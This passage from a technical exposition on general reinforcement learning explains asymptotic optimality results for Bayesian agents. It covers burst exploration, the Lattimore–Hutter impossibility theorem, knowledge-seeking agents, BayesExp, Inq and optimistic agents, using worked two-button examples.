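The guarantee can take a very long time to take effect. At a discount of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is 22 steps, so a burst matches a particular sequence of that length about once in 4.2 million attempts. The expected number of bursts up to step $n$ is about $\ln n$, so the agent may not reach 4.2 million bursts until a step whose number has 1.8 million digits.

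### How long a burst has to be

Suppose that T gives no reward until the agent has pressed it eleven times in a row, and a reward of 1 at every press after that. At a discount of 0.99, continuing to press T is worth $0.99^{11}\approx0.895$, well above the 0.6 from S. An agent whose runs of T never exceed ten presses will not discover this reward. For any fixed run length, the agent would miss the reward behind a lock that needs slightly more presses, so the runs have to grow until they cover the effective horizon. They needn't grow further, because a reward that comes later than that hardly affects the value. Leike states the requirement as exploring infinitely often for an entire effective horizon. His example shows that one full-length run is not enough, because the lock may start to work only at step $k$, for any $k$, so the agent has to keep trying it.

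The share of time the agent spends exploring must also go to zero, since each burst of exploration lowers its value. With a constant horizon, the agent can meet this requirement and still explore in bursts as long as the horizon, because the bursts grow like $\ln n$ and eventually exceed any constant. This can take a very long time. For a discount of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps, and the bursts reach that length only around step $10^{199}$.

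With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ the demands conflict. At step $t$, half of the remaining weight lies beyond step $2t$, so an agent that starts exploring at step 1,000 has to continue until step 2,000 to cover even half of the remaining weight. By then it has spent half its life on a single experiment. Lattimore and Hutter prove the conflict with an environment in which S gives a reward of 1/2 and T gives 1/4. If the agent presses T from step $t$ to step $2t$, its value is at least 1/16 below the best possible throughout the first half of the run, so the average gap over all $2t$ steps is at least 1/64. Making such runs rarer does not help, because the average gap is again at least 1/64 each time one ends.

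A weakly optimal agent must therefore stop making these runs after some step. As before, another environment looks the same to the agent but pays 1 for T once an agent has pressed it from some step $t$ to step $2t$. Pressing T throughout is worth at least $\frac12\times\frac14+\frac12\times1=\frac58$, and the weakly optimal agent never gets more than 1/2. This time the gap is at least 1/8 from some step on, so its average can't go to zero.

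In 2011 the cases in between were open. Lattimore and Hutter expected their method to work for horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of time, and their negative result to hold for those that grow in proportion to time. Blind coin flipping limits the method because the chance of hitting on the right actions halves with every extra step of the horizon. Leike reports two later theorems by Lattimore that nearly close the gap. The first shows that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal unless the horizon's share of the agent's age tends to zero, which excludes all weights of the form $t^{-\beta}$. The second concerns BayesExp, an agent that replaces the coin flips with exploration aimed at gaining information. It is weakly optimal, even in stochastic environments, if that share tends to zero and the horizon never shrinks. This proof covers the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, which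 the burst agent's proof does not. At a tolerance of 0.01 their horizon is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and 9,200 at step one million, so its share of the agent's age falls from 9 per cent to 1 per cent.

Oddly, looking further ahead makes learning harder. As in Orseau's proof, this is because the class contains environments in which a test takes longer the further ahead the agent looks. Removing the discount function doesn't solve the problem. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that adds up its rewards without discounting, in environments where the total can never exceed 1, and find that all the negative results still hold but the positive one does not.

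### Computable policies

The second part of the theorem has the shortest proof. Given a computable policy, we can build an environment that simulates the policy and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy chooses. The policy then always gets 0, although a reward of 1 is available at every step. The proof adapts Putnam's argument against computable predictors, replacing bits with rewards.

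Cohen and colleagues note that a simple modification extends the argument to computable policies that randomise. One way is to reward whichever button the policy is less likely to press, so that its expected reward is never much above 1/2. The gap then stays near 1/2 or above, which rules out weak optimality too. Lattimore and Hutter had doubted that a random number generator would let a computable agent be weakly optimal, but they left the question open.

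They were not very troubled by this part of the theorem, because the hostile environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats, and most of the world isn't built to thwart one particular agent. Another learning agent might be built to do that, and they concede that this could lead to an endless race in complexity. The obstacle can disappear for smaller classes of environments. If a program can list the environments in the class, as it can for deterministic finite Markov decision processes with rational rewards, a computer with a source of random numbers can run the burst-exploring agent exactly as defined.

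### What randomised actions change

Leike and Hutter's 2015 table of proposed standards for agents lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing the 2011 theorem, and they called weak asymptotic optimality the only possible nontrivial standard. Four years later, Cohen and colleagues presented Inq, an agent that explores to gain information and is strongly asymptotically optimal. Both papers are correct, because Leike and Hutter define a policy as a function from histories to actions, so their table covers only deterministic policies, and Inq's policy is randomised. By 2016, Leike and colleagues were already describing strong asymptotic optimality as impossible for deterministic policies and an open question for randomised ones.

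Inq avoids the 2011 result only because its actions are random. Inq's theorem requires a bounded horizon, but geometric discounting provides one, and the 2011 theorem covers geometric discounting. Inq's class also contains every computable environment, deterministic or not. At a discount of 0.9, the two theorems therefore apply to the same deterministic environments and the same values.

Suppose that, in the earlier environment where S gives a reward of 1/2 and T gives 0, the agent chooses at random, pressing T at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, independently each time. Its value is at most $t^{-1/3}/2$ below the best possible, or 0.05 at step 1,000 and 0.005 at step one million, so the gap goes to zero. At a discount of 0.9, a long run is three presses of T in a row, and the probability that one starts at step $t$ is about $1/t$. The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so with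 probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many long runs. The 2011 proof needed a last long run, after which the environment could safely change, but this agent has no last long run. If a long run ever unlocks a reward, the agent finds it and can keep pressing T.

To pass the strong test, an agent must not commit in advance to a period of exploration. The burst-exploring agent is random too, but it must finish every burst it starts. In Dull, its value at the start of a burst at step one million is 0.23 below the best possible, and later bursts are longer and lose more value, so it fails the test. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by letting their agent decide at every step whether to continue an experiment.

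The randomised agent loses no less reward by exploring than a deterministic agent does. It loses the reward on every long run, and the gap stays small only because its value is an average over future coin flips. Fixing the results of all the flips in advance would make the agent a deterministic policy, and the 2011 theorem would apply to it. Averaging seems fair, since neither the agent nor the environment can predict the flips. But people may well assume that a strongly optimal agent eventually stops running experiments that lose reward, and this one never does.

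Asymptotic optimality in mean also requires a randomised agent. When both policy and environment are deterministic, the expected gap equals the actual gap. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling, which acts for a while as if one randomly drawn environment were the true one, achieves optimality in mean under any discount function. The table summarises the results for the class of deterministic computable environments.

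| Discount weights | Horizon at step $t$, tolerance 0.01 | Weak, deterministic policy | Strong, deterministic policy | Strong, randomised policy | In mean, randomised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9^t$ | 44 | possible | impossible | possible | possible |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | about $9.2\sqrt t+21$ | possible | impossible | open | possible |
| $1/(t(t+1))$ | $99t$ | impossible | impossible | open | possible |

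Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that strong optimality is impossible once the horizon grows without limit, because the stretch of future an agent cares about may lengthen faster than the agent can learn to predict it. The environments from the 2011 proof are not enough to show this, even for the weights $1/(t(t+1))$. An agent could start a run of T at each step $2^k$ and, before each further press at a step $s$, end the run with probability $(\log_2 k)/s$. After ending a run, it would press S until the next power of two. The run lasts until step $2^{k+1}$ with probability of about $1/k$, which is 1 in 20 for the run that starts at step 1,048,576. Those probabilities again have an infinite sum, so the agent completes infinitely many such runs and would open any lock of this kind. At every moment it also expects to end the run soon, relative to its horizon, so its value still approaches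 the best possible, though the gap shrinks only about as fast as $1/\log_2 k$. An impossibility proof would need environments that are harder to explore than those where the agent only has to keep repeating one action.

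## Agents that explore to gain information

The burst-exploring agent flips coins even when it has nothing left to learn. An agent that could calculate how much it would learn from an experiment could choose the useful experiments and stop when none were left.

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes a knowledge-seeking agent that has no reward and tries only to explore its world as well as possible. Orseau places it halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and calls it completely autonomous because it doesn't need a teacher to give it rewards. The agent's behaviour depends heavily on how one measures knowledge, and the first measure works only where there is no noise.

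### Surprise and information

The first knowledge-seeking agents look for percepts that their own mixture considers improbable. As Leike defines it, the entropy-seeking value of a policy up to a step $m$ is the expected surprise:

$$V_{\text{Ent}}^{\pi}(h_t)=\mathbb{E}_\xi^\pi\left[-\log_2\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h_t\,a_{t:m})\,\middle|\,h_t\right]$$

For a single press this is the entropy of the next percept, in bits. Under the basic prior, pressing S has an entropy of 0, because the agent already knows that S pays 0.6. Pressing T pays 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9, so its entropy is

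$$0.1\log_2\frac1{0.1}+0.9\log_2\frac1{0.9}\approx0.469$$

and the agent presses T.

If we add a third button, L, which pays 0 and lights a lamp red or green by a fair coin flip, each press of L has an entropy of 1 bit. The agent prefers this to the 0.469 bits from T, so it presses L forever and learns nothing. *AIXIjs (2017)*, a software demonstration of these agents, produces the same failure in a small grid world, where entropy-seeking agents that start next to a noise source never leave it.

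Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, solved this by measuring how much the agent's beliefs change instead of how surprising its percepts are. The information-seeking value of a policy is its expected information gain:

$$V_{\text{IG}}^{\pi}(h_t)=\mathbb{E}_\xi^\pi\left[\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h_{m+1})\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid h_{m+1})}{w(\nu\mid h_t)}\,\middle|\,h_t\right]$$

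The sum is the relative entropy between the agent's beliefs after step $m$ and its beliefs now. If T gives 1, the weight of Good rises from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 3.32 bits. If T gives 0, the weight of Dull rises from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.152 bits. The average is again 0.469 bits. Pressing S or L leaves the weights unchanged, so the gain is 0 and the lamp no longer attracts the agent.

The two measures agree about T because Good and Dull are deterministic. In general,

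$$V_{\text{Ent}}^{\pi}(h_t)=V_{\text{IG}}^{\pi}(h_t)+\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h_t)\,\text{Ent}(\nu^\pi\mid h_t)$$

for a deterministic policy, where the last term is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew its environment. That term is pure noise, and in deterministic environments it is 0.

Like noise, a mixture whose probabilities add up to less than 1, such as Solomonoff's, can mislead the entropy-seeking agent. In Leike's example, there are two equally likely environments and two actions. The first action ends the interaction with probability 0.9 and otherwise shows which environment the agent is in. The second ends it with probability 0.5 and otherwise always produces the same percept. The expected information gain is 0.1 bits for the first action and 0 for the second, but the entropy formula gives them 0.432 and 0.5, so the agent picks the second.

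### Learning about actions not taken

AIXI's forecasts are only guaranteed to become accurate for the actions it takes. Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. They define the agent for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior, but focus mainly on the class of all computable ones.

The reason is easiest to see under slightly stronger conditions. Suppose that the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, that the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and completes each plan before it makes the next, and that the prior has finite entropy:

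$$\text{Ent}(w)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2\frac1{w(\nu)}<\infty$$

The entropy of the prior measures the agent's initial uncertainty in bits, and the agent can't expect to gain more information than that over its lifetime. In the two-button example, the total is 0.469 bits, and one press of T provides all of it. With a longer list of environments, the total is larger but still finite, so the expected gains from all the agent's plans have a finite sum under the agent's own probabilities. Because the true environment $\mu$ has weight $w(\mu)$ in the mixture, the sum under the true probabilities is at most $\text{Ent}(w)/w(\mu)$. The expected gain from the agent's best plan therefore goes to zero with probability 1.

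An inequality connects this to prediction. Write $D(\mu^\pi,\xi^\pi\mid h)$ for the relative entropy between what $\mu$ and the mixture forecast if the agent follows $\pi$ over the planning period. The expected information gain of $\pi$ equals the average of this quantity over all environments in the class, weighted by the posterior, so for every policy $\pi$

$$w(\mu\mid h)\,D(\mu^\pi,\xi^\pi\mid h)\;\le\;V_{\text{IG}}^\pi(h)\;\le\;V_{\text{IG}}^*(h)$$

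The right-hand side goes to zero at the steps where the agent makes a new plan. The posterior weight of the true environment stays above some positive number, as in the proof of the self-optimising theorem. So the forecast error goes to zero for every policy, including those the agent never follows. If the mixture still predicted the consequences of some action wrongly, trying that action would be informative, so the agent would try it.

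But the agent has no reason to use what it learns. Once it has pressed T in Dull, it is indifferent between S and T forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking (2015)* describes both kinds of knowledge seeker as strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Value here means knowledge, so this doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 theorem, which concerns reward.

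Orseau and colleagues also say that their agent avoids inescapable traps, where it would have nothing more to learn. But it avoids them only if it has more to learn elsewhere. Under the version of the prior that gives 0.10 to Good, 0.84 to Dull and 0.06 to Trap, the agent learns nothing from pressing S alone, but pressing T and then S identifies the environment for certain, a gain of 0.787 bits. So it presses T, and the possibility of Trap makes the experiment more attractive.

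### BayesExp

To earn reward as well, an agent has to switch between learning and using what it knows. BayesExp, from Lattimore's *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, does this with a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls to zero. It calculates the largest information gain it could expect over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, its effective horizon at tolerance $\varepsilon_t$. If the gain exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative policy for that entire horizon. Otherwise it follows the Bayes-optimal policy for one step. Then it recalculates.

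At a discount of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries T. Suppose BayesExp has the same discount, the basic prior and the threshold $1/\sqrt t$. The threshold is 0.5 at step 4 and 0.447 at step 5, so BayesExp presses S four times and then starts to explore. The exploration phase lasts eight steps, and the agent presses T during one of them. It then knows its environment, so the available information is 0 and it never explores again. In Dull the agent loses at most 4.8 units of reward during the phase, and in Good it gains 0.4 at every later step.

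BayesExp still explores when 6 per cent of the prior is moved to Trap, because as long as a dogmatic prior leaves some doubt about an action, the agent can gain information by trying it.

The proof that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal uses the finite total of information twice. First, the total limits how often the agent explores. Each exploration phase begins with an expected gain above the current threshold, and the gains have a finite sum, so with probability 1 there is a constant $C$ such that the agent begins at most $C/\varepsilon_n$ phases in its first $n$ steps. If the horizon never shrinks, these phases take up at most a share

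$$\frac{C\,H_n(\varepsilon_n)}{n\,\varepsilon_n}$$

of the time. The designer has to choose a threshold that falls slowly enough for this share to go to zero. With geometric discounting, $1/\sqrt t$ works, because the horizon then grows only like $\ln t$. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ the horizon is about $t/\varepsilon_t$ steps, and the expression grows without limit for any falling threshold.

Second, when BayesExp isn't exploring, no policy offers an information gain above $\varepsilon_t$. By the inequality above, the mixture's forecasts are then nearly right over the horizon for every policy, including that of an agent that knows $\mu$. BayesExp's estimate of the informed agent's value is therefore nearly right, so the Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal in $\mu$. The argument for AIXI lacked this step because AIXI's estimate of that value can stay wrong for ever.

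The proof must also cover steps where BayesExp follows the Bayes-optimal policy but is about to explore, which lowers its value. If exploration were often likely to begin soon, it would often begin, and the first part of the proof limits how often that can happen. These lapses therefore take up a vanishing share of the time. They may never stop entirely, because the agent commits to a full horizon whenever it explores. The 2011 theorem also rules out strong optimality for BayesExp, because BayesExp can be defined without random choices.

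### A version with a deadline

Asymptotic results don't show how long learning takes. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) give a kind of time limit for learning in a finite class of $K$ environments with geometric discounting. Their version of BayesExp keeps a list of plausible environments. It explores when some plausible environment's forecast differs too much from the mixture's under a policy that is optimal for one of the plausible environments or for the mixture. They measure the difference by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. They avoid relative entropy because it can be infinite and they found that it leads to weaker bounds. The agent removes an environment from the list once the sum of its squared differences from the mixture exceeds a fixed limit.

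With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible is at most of the order of

$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\,\log\frac K\delta$$

In this formula, value is the unnormalized discounted sum of rewards, which can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Lattimore and Hutter also construct classes of environments in which every algorithm does badly for almost as long. Their lower bound lacks only the middle factor of the formula, so the worst-case guarantee can't be improved much. The environments can depend on the past in any way and contain any traps, because the bound, like the asymptotic tests, measures the agent's performance from wherever it has ended up.

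The bound has large constants. For two environments, a discount of 0.9, a gap of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1 and a confidence of 95 per cent, it is about 30 million steps. The algorithm needs far fewer steps on the two buttons but is still very cautious. It starts with equal weights on Good and Dull, and although one press of T is enough to identify the environment by Bayes' rule, the wrong environment stays on the list until the ninth exploration phase. Each phase lasts 46 steps, so in Dull the agent presses T up to 414 times. This caution is useful in noisy environments, where a run of unusual percepts could otherwise eliminate the true environment.

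### Inq

BayesExp loses a noticeable amount of value whenever it starts an exploration phase. Inq, the agent of Cohen and colleagues, avoids this by never committing to an experiment. It considers expeditions of every length. An $m$-step expedition is the plan for the next $m$ steps with the highest expected information gain. At every step the agent can start a new expedition, take the next step of one that it could have started earlier, or act Bayes-optimally, and it decides at random. The probability of taking the next step of an $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago is

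$$\rho(h_t,m,k)=\min\left\{\frac1{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V_{\text{IG}}\right\}$$

where $V_{\text{IG}}$ is the information gain that the expedition promised when it began and $\eta$ is a constant. The more the agent expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore, up to a cap that is lower for longer expeditions. The caps for all lengths and starting points add up to exactly 1, so the total probability of exploring never exceeds 1.

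In the two-button example with $\eta=1$ and the gain measured in bits, the one-step expedition alone makes Inq press T with probability 0.469 at the first step. If it presses S instead, it is at least as likely to press T at the next step, so on average it tries T within about two steps. After that, new expeditions have no expected information gain. The agent can still continue expeditions that it planned before it knew the answer, but if it pressed T at the first step, the chance that it is continuing one at step 10 is about 0.5 per cent.

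The theorem that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal requires a bounded horizon and a prior with finite entropy. Cohen and colleagues guarantee finite entropy with prior weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ for some $\varepsilon>0$, which fall slightly faster than the usual ones.

The proof again starts from the finite total of information. To complete an $m$-step expedition, the agent has to choose it $m$ times in a row, each time with the same probability $\rho$, so it succeeds with probability at least $\rho^m$. The expedition promises a gain of at least $\rho/\eta$, so it contributes at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$ to the information that the agent expects to gain. Adding up the contributions gives

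$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_t\rho(h_t,m,0)^{m+1}\right]\le\frac{m\,\eta\,\text{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}$$

The factor $m$ appears because expeditions that start at neighbouring steps overlap. The sum is finite, so $\rho$ goes to zero with probability 1 for every length $m$. The cap is fixed for each $m$, so $\rho$ can go to zero only if the information gain does. Eventually, therefore, there is almost nothing to learn from any $m$-step plan, and the mixture's forecasts become accurate for every such plan.

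The total probability of exploring goes to zero as well. The caps keep the combined probability of long expeditions small, and each of the finitely many shorter ones becomes improbable. With a bounded horizon, nearly all the reward that matters falls within some fixed number of steps $m$. Eventually, Inq follows the Bayes-optimal policy for the next $m$ steps with probability close to 1, and its forecasts for those steps are nearly correct whatever it does. The gap between its value and the best possible value therefore goes to zero.

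This guarantee is as strong as one could ask for, but the exploration behind it is extremely slow. At a discount of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, an expedition needs 22 steps to cover the horizon, and the probability of choosing it is capped at 1/11,132 per step. The agent has to make that choice 22 times in a row, which happens with a probability of at most about $10^{-89}$, compared with one in 4.2 million for a burst of coin flips. Inq may learn much faster in practice, because it can also arrive at the right actions when several expeditions agree on the next action or the Bayes-optimal policy happens to coincide with them, for example, but the proof doesn't establish this.

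The proof does not extend to a growing horizon, because it shows that forecasts are accurate only for a fixed number of steps ahead. The caps add to the difficulty, because the chance of completing an expedition falls faster than exponentially with its length. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a modified Inq could work with a growing horizon.

### Information that does not affect reward

Noise yields no information gain, but useless facts count as much as useful ones. Suppose that the lamp on button L now follows a fixed code of 1,000 bits instead of lighting up at random. All codes are equally likely at the start, and the code has no connection to any reward. Each press of L now yields 1 bit, more than twice as much as T. The Bayes-optimal agent ignores the lamp, but BayesExp, with the same discount and threshold as before, reads more than 950 bits of the code before it first presses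 T. That takes about a thousand steps, at each of which it could have earned 0.6.

The theorems still hold, since the code eventually runs out. But an agent in a rich world could spend a very long time on facts of this kind. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) measures the resulting loss for agents in finite Markov decision processes with episodes of fixed length. In active inference, a theory from cognitive neuroscience, an agent rates an action by its expected reward plus the information it is expected to yield. The paper compares this approach with Bayes-UCBVI, a standard type of learner that adds an allowance for possible error to its estimate of an action's value.

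Information gain works badly at first as an exploration bonus when the reward function is fixed. The error in an estimate from $N$ visits shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, but the information from one more visit shrinks like $1/N$, so the bonus soon becomes too small to cover the error. For example, suppose S gives a reward of 0.6 as usual, and T gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, which is in fact 0.7. The agent starts with a uniform prior over that probability and adds the information gain in nats (units of about 1.44 bits) to the expected reward. It therefore rates T at $0.5+0.193=0.693$ and tries it. There is a 0.3 probability that this press gives no reward. If so, the estimate for T drops to 0.333 and the information gain to 0.137. Their total, 0.470, is less than 0.6, so the agent returns to S permanently.

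Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this happens generally. With a constant weight on information, an agent that always takes the action with the highest total abandons the best action with a probability that doesn't shrink, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. They repair the agent by using the square root of the information gain, multiplied by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor. In the example, even the square root alone raises T's rating to about 0.70, which is enough for the agent to try T again. If the agent's description of the states loses nothing relevant, the repaired agent's regret grows only as the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. But the bound on its regret is still larger than the bound for Bayes-UCBVI, by a factor of up to the square root of the number of states. Even after the repair, seeking information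 brings no advantage when the reward function is fixed.

BayesExp avoids this first failure because it never adds information to reward at a fixed rate. After the unlucky press, 0.137 nats of information about T would remain available, and the falling threshold would eventually drop below that amount.

The lamp problem does have a counterpart in their results. One of their agents also has to learn how observations relate to a smaller set of underlying states. Because it is curious about that relation, it prefers a worse action that leads to many different observations. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes $K$ as long as there are at least $2K+2$ states, or 2,002 states for a thousand episodes. As with the code, the agent keeps losing reward as long as there are new irrelevant observations to collect.

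Seeking information regardless of the reward helps when the reward function can change. In Kandemir and Çelikok's setting, an adversary looks at the agent's data before each episode and then chooses a new reward function. The error allowances of Bayes-UCBVI are reliable for any reward function fixed in advance, but not for one chosen to exploit the errors in its data, and its regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The repaired information seeker, with a uniform prior, still has regret of the order of the square root of the number of steps, because its bonus doesn't depend on the reward. It has this advantage only over learners whose allowances are tailored to one reward function, since older methods that allow for errors in the transition probabilities themselves don't depend on the reward either.

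These theorems are about small worlds that restart after every episode, so they can't establish how much curiosity a general agent should have. But they do make the objection more precise. An agent with one known reward function does better if it seeks only information that could change its decisions. A general agent has to judge from its prior which information that is, and when a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring too soon, it has misjudged this. BayesExp and Inq don't rely on this judgement, so they read the lamp's code even if their prior gives negligible weight to environments in which the code is a password.

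## Agents that act on one hypothesis at a time

BayesExp and Inq read the lamp's code because they seek any information, whether or not it could lead to more reward. An agent can avoid this by trying an action only if that action would be best in some environment that may still be the true one. Button L gives 0 reward in every environment, so such an agent never presses it. Two agents explore this way. The optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment that its history allows. The Thompson-sampling agent draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if that were the true one.

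Both agents can plan without averaging over environments. At a discount of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent never presses T, because Good is improbable and has little weight in the average. An agent that commits to Good, even briefly, presses T.

### Optimism without noise

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, begin with a finite class of deterministic environments. Let $\mathcal{M}_t$ be the set of environments in the class that agree with the history $h_t$. The agent chooses a policy and an environment together,

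$$(\pi^*,\nu^*)\in\arg\max_{\pi,\;\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t}V_\nu^\pi(h_t)$$

and follows $\pi^*$ until a percept contradicts $\nu^*$. Then it removes every environment that the history contradicts and chooses again.

In the two-button example, the optimal value is 1 in Good and 0.6 in Dull, so the agent presses T at the first step. If it gets 1, it stays with T and has lost nothing. If it gets 0, it drops Good and presses S from then on, having lost 0.6 units of reward in total. The prior and the discount factor make no difference, so the agent would still press T first if the probability of Good were one in a million.

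The proof that this works is short. No percept ever contradicts the true environment $\mu$, so the agent can be wrong in this way at most $|\mathcal{M}|-1$ times, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of environments in the class. After the last contradiction it keeps the same hypothesis $\nu^*$ for ever. That hypothesis may still be false, but its forecasts are correct for the actions the agent takes. Hence

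$$V_\mu^{\pi}(h_t)=V_{\nu^*}^{*}(h_t)\ge V_\mu^*(h_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's own policy. The agent receives everything that its hypothesis predicted, which is at least as much as the true environment has to offer. From some step on, its value is therefore exactly the best possible.

The inequality requires $\nu^*$ to remain the most favourable hypothesis as time passes. Suppose another surviving environment later had a higher optimal value. Both environments produce the same percepts up to that point, so following $\pi^*$ until then and switching to the other environment's optimal policy would have been worth more from the beginning, and the agent would have chosen that environment instead of $\nu^*$.

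The same reasoning limits the number of bad steps. If the current hypothesis survives the next $\ell$ steps, the agent receives the predicted rewards for $\ell$ steps, and everything later has a weight of only $\gamma^\ell$. Its value is then at most $\gamma^\ell$ below the best possible. A gap of more than $\varepsilon$ can therefore occur only during the last $\ln\varepsilon/\ln\gamma$ steps before a contradiction. In the slightly sharper form given by Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, the total number of such steps is at most

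$$\left(|\mathcal{M}|-1\right)\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount of 0.9 and a gap of 0.01, this allows 46 steps for each wrong environment, or about 46,000 steps for a class of 1,000.

This doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. Their proof requires the class to contain an environment that changes after the agent's last long test, whenever that test occurs, and a finite class can't contain one for every possible time.

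### Counting laws instead of environments

A bound proportional to the number of environments is the best possible in general. The earlier password example has 1,048,576 environments, one for each 20-bit password, and each failed attempt rules out only one.

But a single observation often rules out many environments at once. Suppose there are 20 buttons, each of which either always pays 1 or always pays 0. This class also has 1,048,576 environments, but a press that pays 0 rules out half of them. Sunehag and Hutter describe such classes using laws. A law predicts some features of the next percept in some situations and makes no prediction otherwise, and an environment is a set of compatible laws that together predict everything. The button example has 40 laws, two for each button, and each environment combines 20 of them. Each contradiction eliminates at least one law, and the 20 true laws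 are never eliminated, so the agent is wrong at most 20 times instead of 1,048,575.

Only the way of counting the agent's mistakes has changed. A password also has 20 binary parts, but a failed attempt doesn't show which bits were wrong. It can therefore refute only a complete environment, not an individual law, so counting laws does not help.

### Optimism with noise

In a stochastic environment, the history may never rule out a false hypothesis. Sunehag and Hutter therefore remove an environment when the probability it assigns to the history is less than $z$ times the highest probability assigned by any environment in the class. A hypothesis can stop being the most favourable without failing this test, so the agent has to choose again at every step.

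With probability at least $1-z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$, the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. The proof first shows that the agent probably keeps the true environment $\mu$. For any rival $\nu$, the ratio $\nu(h_t)/\mu(h_t)$ starts at 1 and, like the ratio in the proof of the self-optimising theorem, is never expected to rise. By a standard inequality, the probability that such a ratio ever reaches $1/z$ is at most $z$. Summing over the $|\mathcal{M}|-1$ rivals, the probability that the agent ever removes $\mu$ is at most $z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$.

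The ratio also converges with probability 1. If its limit is 0, the agent eventually removes the rival. Otherwise, the rival's forecasts under the agent's policy converge to the true ones. So all the remaining environments eventually give nearly the same forecasts of what the agent will receive, and the rest of the argument is the same as without noise.

Suppose again that pressing T in Good gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and a reward of 0 otherwise, and set $z$ to 0.01. Good has an optimal value of 0.8, so the agent presses T. Each reward of 0 has probability 0.2 in Good and 1 in Dull, so after three zeros in a row the ratio is 0.008 and the agent removes Good. If the environment is Good, this happens with probability 0.008, which is below the guaranteed limit of 0.01. The Bayes-optimal agent with a discount of 0.9 and even odds abandons Good after a single reward of 0 on the first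 press, which has probability 0.2 if the environment is Good.

The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An agent that removes Good by mistake never reconsiders it and loses 0.2 at every later step. For a fixed $z$, the optimistic agent therefore fails all three tests of asymptotic optimality in this example, although the designer can make this mistake as unlikely as desired by lowering $z$. For a class of 1,000 environments, keeping the total risk to 5 per cent requires a $z$ of about 0.00005.

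### Accepting both sides of a bet

Treating the best case as certain is unreasonable by the usual standards, which Sunehag and Hutter derive from axioms about bets. A bet specifies a gain or loss for each possible outcome. If an agent accepts a bet exactly when it would reject the opposite bet (except for bets it is indifferent to) and satisfies a few weaker conditions, it behaves as if it maximised expected value under a single probability distribution, as AIXI does.

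Sunehag and Hutter drop half of this symmetry. Their agent must still accept the opposite of any bet it rejects, but it may also accept both sides of a bet. It then behaves as if it had a set of distributions and accepted any bet with a positive expected value under at least one of them. This rule takes the maximum expected value over the set, whereas Wyeth and Hutter's worst-case rule for the missing probability takes the minimum over such a set.

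A gambler who accepted both sides of every bet could lose money for certain. Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent takes only one action at a time and learns an outcome only if it accepts the bet. They also use the axioms to criticise agents that explore purely for information. Suppose that one option is known to return between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. The first is more uncertain, but its highest possible return is below the second's lowest, so there is no reason to try it. They would, however, allow an agent to choose a third option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85. If all values in that range are equally likely, its average is only 0.525, so choosing it makes sense only if the agent can later use what it learns.

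The weaker axioms also allow an agent with several universal mixtures, each based on a different machine, which acts on the one with the highest optimal value. To see what this achieves, start with a single mixture $\xi$ and an agent $\pi$ that is Bayes-optimal for it, so that $V_\xi^\pi=V_\xi^*$. At the history the agent has reached, its gap is then

$$V_\mu^*-V_\mu^\pi=\left(V_\mu^*-V_\xi^*\right)+\left(V_\xi^\pi-V_\mu^\pi\right)$$

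The second bracket goes to zero because on-policy estimates converge. If the mixture is eventually optimistic, meaning $V_\xi^*\ge V_\mu^*$, the first bracket is never positive from then on, and the agent becomes optimal. With a finite set of mixtures, only one needs to be optimistic at each time, though all must give the true environment positive weight.

In the two-button example with a discount of 0.99, suppose the agent has two priors. Under the basic prior, trying T is worth 0.635. The other prior moves slightly more than 6 per cent of the probability to Trap, which makes pressing S the best policy at 0.6. The agent acts on the basic prior and presses T. A single dogmatic prior can no longer prevent exploration, so the choice of machine is less critical. But no finite set of universal mixtures can be optimistic in every computable environment, because the agent would then be a deterministic,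 strongly asymptotically optimal policy, and Lattimore and Hutter proved that none exists.

### Optimism in infinite classes

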